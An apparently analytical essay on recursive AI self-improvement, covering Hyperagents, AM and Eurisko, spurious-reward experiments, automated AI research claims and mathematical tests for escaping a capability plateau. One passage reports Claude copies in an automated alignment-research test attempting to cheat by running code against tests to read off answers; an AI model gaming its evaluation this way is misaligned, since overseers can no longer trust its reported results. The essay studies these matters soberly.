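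The team ran each method for 100 iterations on two jobs: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated robot. These are the median scores from five runs on held-out tests, each on a scale where higher is better:

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
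| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the initial improver kept fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original machine's instructions were written for coding agents, and its failure on other work supports Liu and van der Schaar. But the scores of zero in paper review exaggerate the contrast, because the initial agent failed to give its answers in the required format and part of the improvement came from fixing that. Hyperagents, which can edit its own procedure, also did about as well as the version whose fixed procedure people had customized, and the difference was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, where the original instructions were suitable, Hyperagents started from a lower score and reached 26.7% after 80 iterations, which is about level with the original's 30.7% given that lower start.

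The improver did develop useful methods. It wrote code to track scores across versions, and it kept notes that later versions read. In one case, it noted that an early paper reviewer had been too harsh and that a later one had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, so the next version aimed between the two.

These methods also gave the loop a head start on new work. The team froze improvers from the earlier runs and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the agents' median accuracy was 0.63, whereas agents built by the initial improver stayed at zero. Transferring only the improver worked almost as well as transferring the whole program. But transfer did not clearly raise the final accuracy when the team let the improvers keep changing for 200 iterations. Starting from scratch led to 0.61 and starting from a transferred program led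 to 0.64, a difference that could easily be chance.

Whether self-editing helps also depends on the language model. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had models repeatedly try to improve a short program for improving other programs. With GPT-4 the program got better on average, but with GPT-3.5 it got worse. This fits Lenat's explanation that Eurisko couldn't program well enough to edit its own control code.

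A 100-iteration run of Hyperagents used about 84 million tokens, 33 million to write modifications and 51 million to test them. The language model, tasks, evaluator, number of iterations and rule for selecting parents all stayed fixed. In a preliminary experiment, Hyperagents could also rewrite the selection rule, but its versions did not beat the handwritten one.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing parents in four pools of agents. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of them, so a better selection rule would be valuable. A loop could measure an agent's potential directly by creating and testing its descendants. But with 20 candidates, five descendants each and 60 tasks per descendant, choosing a single parent would take 6,000 attempts. The regress returns here because deciding which agent to improve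 would itself require so much testing.

Wang and colleagues also tested agents produced by four harness-editing methods, including Hyperagents, on banking and command-line tasks. Of 16 evolved agents, 11 were more reliable than the agents they started from, and eight of those 11 cost more per attempt. Each of the 16 solved some tasks that its original agent never solved in eight attempts, but failed at others that the original had solved. Part of this turnover is probably chance, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will often miss it in eight attempts. Still, an average score can hide damage from a self-edit, and checking for that damage takes more testing.

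### Learning lessons about training

Notes like those in Hyperagents are meant to stop a loop from repeating its mistakes. In *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for "scientific amnesia" in the repeated training of a language model. A training system with scientific amnesia fails to build up knowledge about methods. For example, it may have to rediscover a learning rate that already worked on a similar problem.

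The team at Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three successive campaigns on programming problems, each starting from the previous result. They compared five ways of choosing the training settings, including picking them at random, reusing the best settings from similar past campaigns, and having a small model reason about earlier results. Peak scores fell between the first and third campaigns under every method except a fixed, cautious schedule that ignored past results.

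This is weak evidence for such a striking name. Each method had only one run, and the scores moved in steps of one-sixteenth, and three of the four declines were a single step. The campaigns also differed in difficulty, so a score could fall even if the system had retained every lesson. When the team repeated the experiment with up to three runs per method, reusing past settings did best, but no two methods differed by more than chance could explain. Lin and colleagues therefore claim to have found a way to diagnose the problem, not a way to fix it. Their results do show that giving a training system a memory doesn't guarantee that it will choose better settings.

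Liu and van der Schaar are right that fixed procedures can hold a loop back, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding instructions did on non-coding tasks, but not every fixed procedure is a serious limit. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with a learning algorithm it could not change. Some part of any real system has to stay fixed for the regress to end, even in designs such as *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), where the evaluators also evolve. A fixed part does the most harm when the loop has outgrown it and can't detect this. In that case, a person usually has to step in.

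## Human contributions on which apparently autonomous loops depend

Published accounts of self-improvement loops don't always make clear when a person intervened. Readers may then credit the program with work that its builder did, or with an idea that the readers themselves supplied when they interpreted its output. Critics raised both possibilities about AM within a decade of its appearance.

### AM's description and its code

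In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They worried about a common style of research in which someone builds a large program, prints a few striking results, and publishes a theory of how it works. They pointed out that the program makes the theory look credible even if the theory doesn't match the program.

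Lenat had presented the agenda as AM's whole control structure. Ritchie and Hanna found rules that didn't seem to fit such a simple scheme, such as some that depended on what other rules had already tried. They also found important terms that Lenat had left undefined. One rule applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", but a program needs an exact test for similarity, and that test might produce most of what readers credit to the rule.

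The user was another possible source of AM's results. One of AM's rules raised the priority of every task involving a concept that the user had recently mentioned, so a user who recognized primes and referred to them would have steered AM towards number theory. The names that the user gave to concepts had no such effect, and AM would have worked the same way if primes had been labelled G0042.

Lenat answered an early version of the critique in 1982 and conceded most of the details. Some rules were in a separate list, which AM ran whenever the priority of its top task fell below a threshold. AM also ran through the relevant rules twice, so a rule could check whether the others had found anything. Several rules that the thesis presented separately were combined in large blocks of code, and AM had about 150 such blocks instead of 243 rules. Lenat maintained that the control structure was as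 simple as he had reported and that the complexity was in the rules.

Lenat also said that the obscure parts were central to AM's success because they contained its methods for writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. He had called some of this code "hacks", but insisted that it contained knowledge about Lisp and none about mathematics. If so, AM had no hidden store of mathematical answers, which fits Lenat and Brown's later explanation of its success. But readers had to rely on his word. Lenat agreed with the critics' call for better reporting, but wished they had chosen someone else's program.

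People who knew the work well made similar complaints. Bobrow (1981), in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, told Lenat that a draft read like a funding proposal and that its "advertising" obscured the results. Dietterich called AM a success as a demonstration but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped. Haase was kinder, noting that Lenat had tried to explain AM's problems, which was unusual in a field that normally moved on after a few examples. But Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that very little later work had built on AM, whose behaviour was hard to replicate or extend.

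### Credit for the Traveller fleets

Lenat was more open about his part in Eurisko's best-known success, winning the Traveller tournament. He attributed about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone.

Lenat and his colleagues first added 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, describing the weapons, the kinds of damage and the rules of the game. Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then ran for 1,300 hours, and the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. After roughly every 12 hours of computing, or around a hundred times in all, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked.

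Eurisko seems to have produced the designs itself. The starting fleet was close to the design the game's publishers had calculated to be best, and most other players brought something similar. Eurisko's 1981 fleet instead had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nobody on the team had played the game before, so they are unlikely to have steered the program towards a fleet they already had in mind.

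Lenat also played a part at the tournament. Eurisko had discovered in simulation that a tiny, fast ship could be impossible to hit. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's side were losing, it could leave this ship at the front, repair the others behind it and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

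Lenat's 60/40 split is hard to justify if neither side could have won alone. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain, averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. Here, whichever party joins second adds the entire win, so each gets half. Lenat's percentages are better read as an impression of how much each side did.

Ren and colleagues recount Schmidhuber's objection that the user served as Eurisko's evaluation signal. The objection is strong for heuristics, since Lenat judged them by hand, but weaker for fleets, because simulated battles determined which fleet won. Lenat thought Eurisko would eventually have corrected the errors he caught, but only after wasting a great deal of time. If he was right, his reviews sped up the loop but weren't essential to it. A long run without his reviews would have tested this.

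### What the recovered code can settle

Such a test became more realistic after Lenat died in 2023. He had kept Eurisko's code private and later said he had no copy of AM or Eurisko. That November, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame found both programs in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, by searching for filenames given in Lenat's thesis. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected Lenat's files until his death.

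The discovery ruled out the suspicion that the programs had never existed in anything like the form Lenat described. Another programmer later got Eurisko running with almost no changes, and the repository for Lenat's program explains how to run it on Medley, a modern version of its original Lisp system. The instructions don't include any results, though, and running the program doesn't necessarily reproduce its old discoveries.

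It is also unclear whether the recovered Eurisko is the version that won the tournaments. White_Flame found files related to Traveller, but they were mixed in with other material. Lenat did much of his later work at Xerox in a saved memory image that he kept running for years, and a former colleague believes this image is lost. AM is easier to check, because the files in white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* could be compared with a printout in Stanford's library, Lenat (1975), *AM coding in Interlisp*.

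*Executable Archaeology* (2026) revived the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic, using more than 99% original code. The program proved 16 of the 23 theorems attempted, which is consistent with historical accounts. No comparably thorough study of AM or Eurisko seems to have appeared. Such a study could compare AM's runs with Lenat's published trace and test how many of its discoveries AM still makes when the user types nothing. Eurisko's MyCreator slot records whether a person or a heuristic made each concept, so researchers could use it to count much of Lenat's direct contribution.

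### Random rewards and remembered benchmarks

Few modern loops have a person reviewing their rules daily, but people still choose the base model and supply the pretraining text, problems, verifier and harness. They also decide when to stop and which runs to report. The influence of pretraining text is the hardest of these to assess because it can be mistaken for the effect of later training.

A 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards*, made this clear. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on the MATH500 problems:

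| What the training rewarded | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This is surprising because a random reward $r_i$ is equally likely to favour any answer. Its difference from the group's mean, $r_i-\bar r$, averages zero, so the basic update should not push the model in any particular direction.

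Shao and colleagues attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits each update and holds back rare tokens more than common ones. With clipping, even random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Before training, the Qwen model wrote out its reasoning as Python code in about 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. After training with spurious rewards, it did so in more than 90%. This habit was associated with higher accuracy in Qwen's mathematics models. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked such a useful habit, gained little from random rewards and sometimes got worse.

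*Reasoning or Memorization?*, published later in 2025 by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, offered a less favorable explanation, that spurious rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers it had seen in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It reproduced none in a set of problems published after its release. The model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH500 questions in pretraining.

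To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random or wrong rewards did not. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning with correct rewards can teach Qwen something it hasn't memorized, and that random rewards can't. It doesn't fully settle whether memory or the coding habit explains the gains on MATH500, because writing code without running it may not help much with long calculations. Both could have contributed.

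Either way, most of what looked like learning on that test came from pretraining. The experiment is also a control for claims of self-improvement. A model rewarded for giving its own most common answer gained 27.1 points, apparently without outside help. Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, so the information in the model's most common answers can account for at most about 6 of the 27.1.

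### The starting model and "zero data"

The base model also matters when tests aren't contaminated. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. With the same training, a Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and a Llama model about 30%. The Qwen model already tended to check its work and to back up from dead ends. When the team showed the Llama model examples of these behaviours before the training, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Llama had lacked these behaviours, and the experimenters could supply them with a small amount of text.

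In Absolute Zero, a single model writes small programming problems and learns to solve them. The "zero" means that it uses no training problems from outside. The loop needed only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and even that was optional. But its main models started from Qwen models already pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, and the versions specialized in programming had been trained on another 5.5 trillion. People also chose the three kinds of problem, wrote the prompts and reward formulas, supplied the Python system that checks answers, and banned software packages that might be unsafe.

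The results depended a good deal on the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points on average, less than a third of what a Qwen programming model of similar size gained. More than general ability seems to have been involved, because the Qwen programming model scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size before the loop, but 0.7 points higher afterwards. Its earlier training on extra human-written code had apparently prepared it to learn from the loop.

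Absolute Zero does not need people to write problems, which may save considerable work, but it relies on them for nearly everything the model knew at the start. AlphaGo Zero, which the name recalls, started from random play, so people had contributed only the rules of Go and the design of the learning system.

### Problems, harnesses and the choice of what to report

Some human contributions are easier to replace than others. The few human-written problems in R-Few helped self-play but weren't essential to it, and Hyperagents did about as well as people at adapting an agent's instructions to new work. Human work on verifiers has been harder to replace, since AI auditors tend to miss tests that are too lenient.

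Choosing when to stop training can also be a hidden human contribution. In the training run that Yue and colleagues followed, stopping after a third of the steps would have kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the lost coverage. But to find that point, someone has to test the model on problems with known answers that the loop didn't train on. The final model then looks like the product of training alone, even though the loop had no way to detect when to stop.

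People also choose which results to publish, and that choice matters more when tests are small. Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues reran recent reasoning models for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). When they changed only the random seed, scores on small competition sets varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. Many reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared when the models were tested under the same conditions. If a method has no effect and its scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, a team that runs it ten times and reports the best run will, on average, show a gain of about 8 points. The team doesn't have to intend this, because abandoning a run that looks bad early on has a similar effect.

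### Claims about automated AI research

The most ambitious loop would have AI systems do the research that produces their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. Humans also supervise the work that Anthropic counts as led by Claude.

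Errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain all of the rise, because it is so large, but the number is weak evidence of how close the loop is to running by itself. If it measures working time, then even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the remaining 74% would limit the overall speedup to about 1.35 times. The number also doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions. A person who spends a morning choosing a direction may determine what a hundred agents do for the next week.

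The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was also OpenAI's own assessment. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's September 2026 article *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

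That share matters more for a loop than for a company that wants help with single tasks. Suppose half of the tasks need no intervention, which is slightly generous. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, and the tasks are independent, it would finish without human help about once in 1,000 attempts. The share also covers only successful tasks, and it doesn't distinguish small interventions, such as granting permission to use a computer, from large ones, such as spotting that the agent has misunderstood the question.

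Anthropic has also tested Claude as a team of automated alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The question was how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap that training recovers,

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. By Anthropic's account, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and nine copies of Claude then reached 97% in five more days. But people had chosen a problem with a single number to improve, which few research questions have, and had given each copy a different starting direction because otherwise they settled on similar ideas. They also had to catch attempts to cheat, such as running code against the tests to read off the right answers.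 When Anthropic tried the best method on a larger model in its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less impressive result from an outside test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

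Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the failure came where the work had no automatic score, whereas Anthropic's researchers did well on a problem that had one. Together the studies suggest that running experiments is now much easier to automate than deciding which results to believe. In both cases, the people who chose the questions also did part of the work.

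### When inheritance counts against autonomy

Human scientists also depend on other people's work. Mathematicians prove theorems without first rediscovering arithmetic, and most physicists learned their methods from textbooks. If a physicist's discovery is called autonomous, it would be unfair to deny the word to a language model's discovery only because the model was trained on the same books.

This objection is right about pretraining in general. Knowledge that a system receives once, before the loop begins, doesn't stop the loop from improving by itself. The same is true of the 146 concepts that Lenat's team gave Eurisko, which only described the game. But if the knowledge includes the answers, it counts against a claim of discovery. A model that can complete half of MATH500 word for word, for example, hasn't shown any ability to solve those problems.

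Some loops need human help in every round, such as Lenat's reviews or the work of people who repair tests or choose the next research question. These people are still part of the loop, because the next round would fail or drift if they left. Their earlier contribution would count as an inheritance only if the next round could go ahead without them. A single scientist isn't fully autonomous either, since scientists rely on reviewers and colleagues. But the scientific community as a whole trains its own reviewers and finds its own problems, so the fair comparison is between that community and everything the AI loop needs for another round.

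A contribution that people make before a loop starts may need to be renewed while it runs. A fixed set of 17,000 problems looks like a one-time contribution when training begins, but once the model solves nearly all of them, someone has to supply harder ones. A short run can therefore look autonomous simply because it ends before it has used up what people supplied.

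## What evidence would show that a loop has escaped the plateau

A short run also reveals little about how far a loop could go. Suppose a loop's first round of improvement adds 10 points to its score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. In general, if the first gain is $g_1$ and each gain is $r$ times the last, the total after $n$ rounds is

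$$g_1\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

When $r$ is below 1, this total approaches a plateau of $g_1/(1-r)$. When $r$ is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points, so the total never plateaus.

### Why a rising curve is not enough

| Rounds | Total gain, $r = 0.5$ | Total gain, $r = 0.9$ | Total gain, $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 30 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 41.0 | 50 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 87.8 | 200 |
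| Limit | 20 | 100 | None |

After three rounds, a loop with $r = 0.9$ is only 2.9 points behind a loop with $r = 1$. If scores vary by 3 points from run to run, the two can't be told apart, even though only the first will level off, at 100. Estimating $r$ from successive gains is no easier. In the self-play system Agent0, for example, the ratio between successive gains was 0.24 and then 1.2, and the second ratio was above 1 because of a 0.3-point difference between gains.

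Real loops need not have a constant $r$. If each gain is 10 divided by the round number, the gains shrink towards zero (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5) but their total has no limit. The total is still only about 75 after 1,000 rounds, so such a loop would have escaped the plateau mathematically but not in practice. A test scored out of 100 creates the opposite problem, because the curve has to flatten near a perfect score even if the system is still improving.

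Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks down a quantity that plays much the same role as $r$. It resembles the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing and integration, and $\sigma$ is how much harder further progress becomes after the same gain. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 10%, 60% of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 8% harder. Then $\mathcal{R} = 0.6 \times 10/8 = 0.75$, and the effect of the gain shrinks toward zero over successive rounds.

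In the basic version of this model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$. Burtsev points out that fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. In one illustrative simulation, feedback cut the time to reach a distant level of capability from 96 years to 74, even though $\mathcal{R}$ never reached 1.

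A loop can also pass the threshold and then fall back below it as a line of research runs out of easy discoveries. While it is above the threshold, the length of each round limits how fast it can improve. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and a round takes at least half a year, an advantage can grow by a factor of at most $1.5^2 = 2.25$ a year. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise argues that growth faster than exponential would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the cycle.

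Measuring one laboratory at a time could miss the threshold for self-sustaining improvement. Suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of its own next improvement and 0.4 units of the other's. Alone, each laboratory's improvements would shrink every round, but if both start with one unit, each has 1.1 units in the next round.

### Five tests

Chen and colleagues describe measurement good enough for governance as the most neglected part of self-improvement research. A useful test has to compare the loop with another possible source of the same gains.

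| Test | Design | Control | Result that would count against escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen human inputs | Stop all human work on the loop, hold its computing power constant and continue for many rounds | A copy that people keep maintaining | Gains die away in the frozen copy but continue in the maintained one |
| Equal compute | Add up all the compute the loop used, including failed attempts | The starting system, with the same compute spent on plain sampling or retraining | The control does as well |
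| Better improver | Have a late version of the system improve a fresh agent on a fixed budget | An early version with the same agent and budget | The late version produces no larger gain |
| Invented concepts | Give the system new tasks and a fixed search budget | The same system without the concepts it invented | It solves the same tasks either way |
| Historical cutoff | Train a model only on text from before a discovery, then give it the evidence available at the time | A model of the same size whose training text includes later work | Only the control finds the discovery, or the older model needs hints that give it away |

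The freeze has to stop people from repairing verifiers, writing new problems or choosing which run to keep, but the loop can still receive evidence from outside. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) distinguishes a system that works without people from one that receives no outside evidence. An agent that reads instruments and runs its own experiments could keep doing so during the test.

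The test also needs enough rounds for a decline in gains to be noticeable. Twenty would be enough if $r = 0.9$, because a first gain of 10 points would shrink to about 1.4 by the 20th round. Twenty rounds are practical for a system that edits its own harness, but they would take many years if each round meant training a large model. If the frozen and maintained copies level off together, there may be nothing left to learn in the subject, as when Soar had learned enough rules to cover every four-block problem.

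LEGO-Prover's advantage over plain prompting disappeared when both had the same compute budget. A system can also be compared with human labour at the same price. According to The Decoder, METR, the evaluation nonprofit, made such a comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% took them about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

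Six AI models then worked on a version that people had already optimized heavily. Each could spend up to $10,000, enough to buy about a 4% improvement from human contributors at METR's estimated price, and they made only small improvements. The starting point affects how much an agent can gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, in response to a common view that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If that view is right, a new agent will produce a burst of gains on almost any neglected code and then slow down.

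A loop can pass the improver test and still plateau. Suppose each version finds improvements 20% faster than the last, but the remaining improvements are 30% harder to find. Then $r = 1.2/1.3$, or about 0.92. The test should therefore require the late version to improve both the fresh agent and a system as advanced as itself. Hyperagents reports results for part of this test. Its evolved improvers gave new work a head start, but the advantage had mostly disappeared after 200 iterations.

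The test of invented concepts applies Cao and Yang's requirement that a new concept bring some tasks within the search budget. Someone who has not seen the concepts should choose the tasks, since otherwise they may be designed to suit the concepts. Giving the control ten times the budget also helps. If it then solves the same tasks, the concepts saved a good deal of searching, but more hardware would have achieved the same result. If researchers claim that a loop has no plateau, they should also remove its early concepts and rerun the later rounds. If the later discoveries still appear, the vocabulary was growing without contributing much to them.

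A discovery with a numerical check would suit the historical test well. In 1885, the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for four wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

$$\lambda = 364.56\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}\ \text{nanometres}.$$

Setting $n$ to 3, 4, 5 and 6 in Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres. A model trained on text up to 1884 could receive those four numbers and look for the pattern. The right formula also predicts a fifth wavelength, 397.0, so the judges could check an answer without comparing it with Balmer's.

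A modern preface in a scanned book could leak the answer into the training text. Far less old text exists than new, so the model might fail only because it was too weak, which is why the control has to be the same size. Giving the model exactly the right four numbers also solves much of the problem for it. BACON, a symbolic program that Pat Langley began in the 1970s, rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from data that people had already reduced to distances and orbital periods. A single rediscovery would show only that the system can take one such step. A series of discoveries, each using the earlier ones, would be evidence that the loop had escaped the plateau.

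### Steady growth with outside help

AI companies are unlikely to stop their researchers' work to run an experiment, so most evidence about the largest loops comes from trends. One of the best-known measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra equals about 16 points a year.

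This steady pace is compatible with very different loops. Suppose outside inputs, such as more chips and more staff, add $e$ points each year, and the loop adds $r$ times the previous year's gain:

$$g_{t+1} = e + r\,g_t.$$

When $r$ is below 1, the yearly gain settles at $e/(1-r)$. Every row of the table below gives the same straight line, with a gain of 15 points a year.

| Loop's $r$ | Points a year from outside inputs | Total further gain if the outside contribution stopped |
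|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 135 |

Only the last column distinguishes the loops, and observing it would require something like the freeze test. In practice, the outside inputs have been growing very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at leading laboratories grow two- to threefold. Spending on AI agents is also rising. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher goes from using almost no AI agent time in February 2026 to using roughly $600 worth a day by late August.

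The straight line is some evidence against a very strong loop. If $r$ were 1 and outside inputs also contributed, the yearly gain would rise every year. But the index has no natural unit, so a straight line on it could be a curve on another scale. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, define capability as the exponential of the index, so steady growth in points becomes exponential growth in capability.

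A change of pace is also hard to interpret. Anthropic has used a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress as a criterion in its safety assessments. That would be an enormous change, but $r = 0.5$ is enough to produce it in this model. If outside inputs add 7.5 points a year and $r$ jumps from 0 to 0.5, the yearly gains are 7.5, 11.3, 13.1 and 14.1, approaching 15. Progress accelerates for several years and ends up twice as fast, but the gains would still shrink toward zero without the outside inputs.

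### Estimates of the feedback's strength

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the loop's own contribution. They ask whether progress would speed up if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stayed fixed, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. They take both to triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The last term is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch's index. The middle term is the extra research effort that comes from one more point of capability. It therefore has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

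To compare this with experience, they use two models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's researchers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required nearly a twelvefold increase.

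With these figures, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. If that product equals $r$, the loop could already be progressing about 2.3 times as fast as it would with outside inputs alone, but it could not sustain the acceleration by itself.

The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The threshold is higher if research effort is growing much faster than threefold, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The fourfold figure is also probably too generous, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

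The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and adds that better data are needed. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as technical workers reported in a METR survey, the formula above would give a similar answer of about 3.6 to 7.3 times. Much of the apparent gap between the two estimates could therefore come from how far one trusts researchers' reports of their own productivity.

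Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also reports Naam's view that OpenAI's data on research tasks show AI can still automate only short stretches of the work. This matters for $r$ because a faster step helps little if people still have to connect it to the next one. But the data describe what agents could do at one time, and a loop's strength can change. Dwarkesh Patel, whom the same post cites, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very suddenly once persistence on many small problems began to produce results. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the benefit per point is rising.

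A loop can fall short of the threshold for an intelligence explosion without reaching a plateau. Suppose outside inputs stay fixed and efficiency grows at a rate proportional to its square root. If efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year, it reaches 36 after 10 years and 2,601 after 100. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling, but efficiency never stops rising. Evidence against an intelligence explosion is therefore weaker evidence against an escape from the plateau. However, the model assumes that there are always more improvements to find, which was in doubt for AM and Eurisko.

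### Evidence from Anthropic's own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

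Keeping the task fixed makes the comparison between models fair, and it shows that they have become much better at optimizing code. But Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real speedup in training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. If the code had already been within 10% of its best possible speed, no model could have gained more than about 11%. The small gains on NanoGPT, which people had already done most of the work of optimizing, are probably closer to what to expect in a mature training system.

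The experiment also covers only part of the test for a better improver. It shows that later Claude models are better at one kind of improvement, but people and growing amounts of compute helped produce those models. The faster code is not used to train the next Claude, so the experiment does not contain a complete self-improvement loop.

The fourfold productivity figure is the median estimate from a March 2026 poll that asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads has a similar weakness, because it measures activity instead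 of how much that activity speeds up development of the next model.

The most direct evidence so far is METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. According to Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This addresses the question much more directly than a benchmark trend because METR tried to separate the causes. But the data are not public, the measure of capability is Anthropic's own, and staff and experimental compute remain other possible causes.

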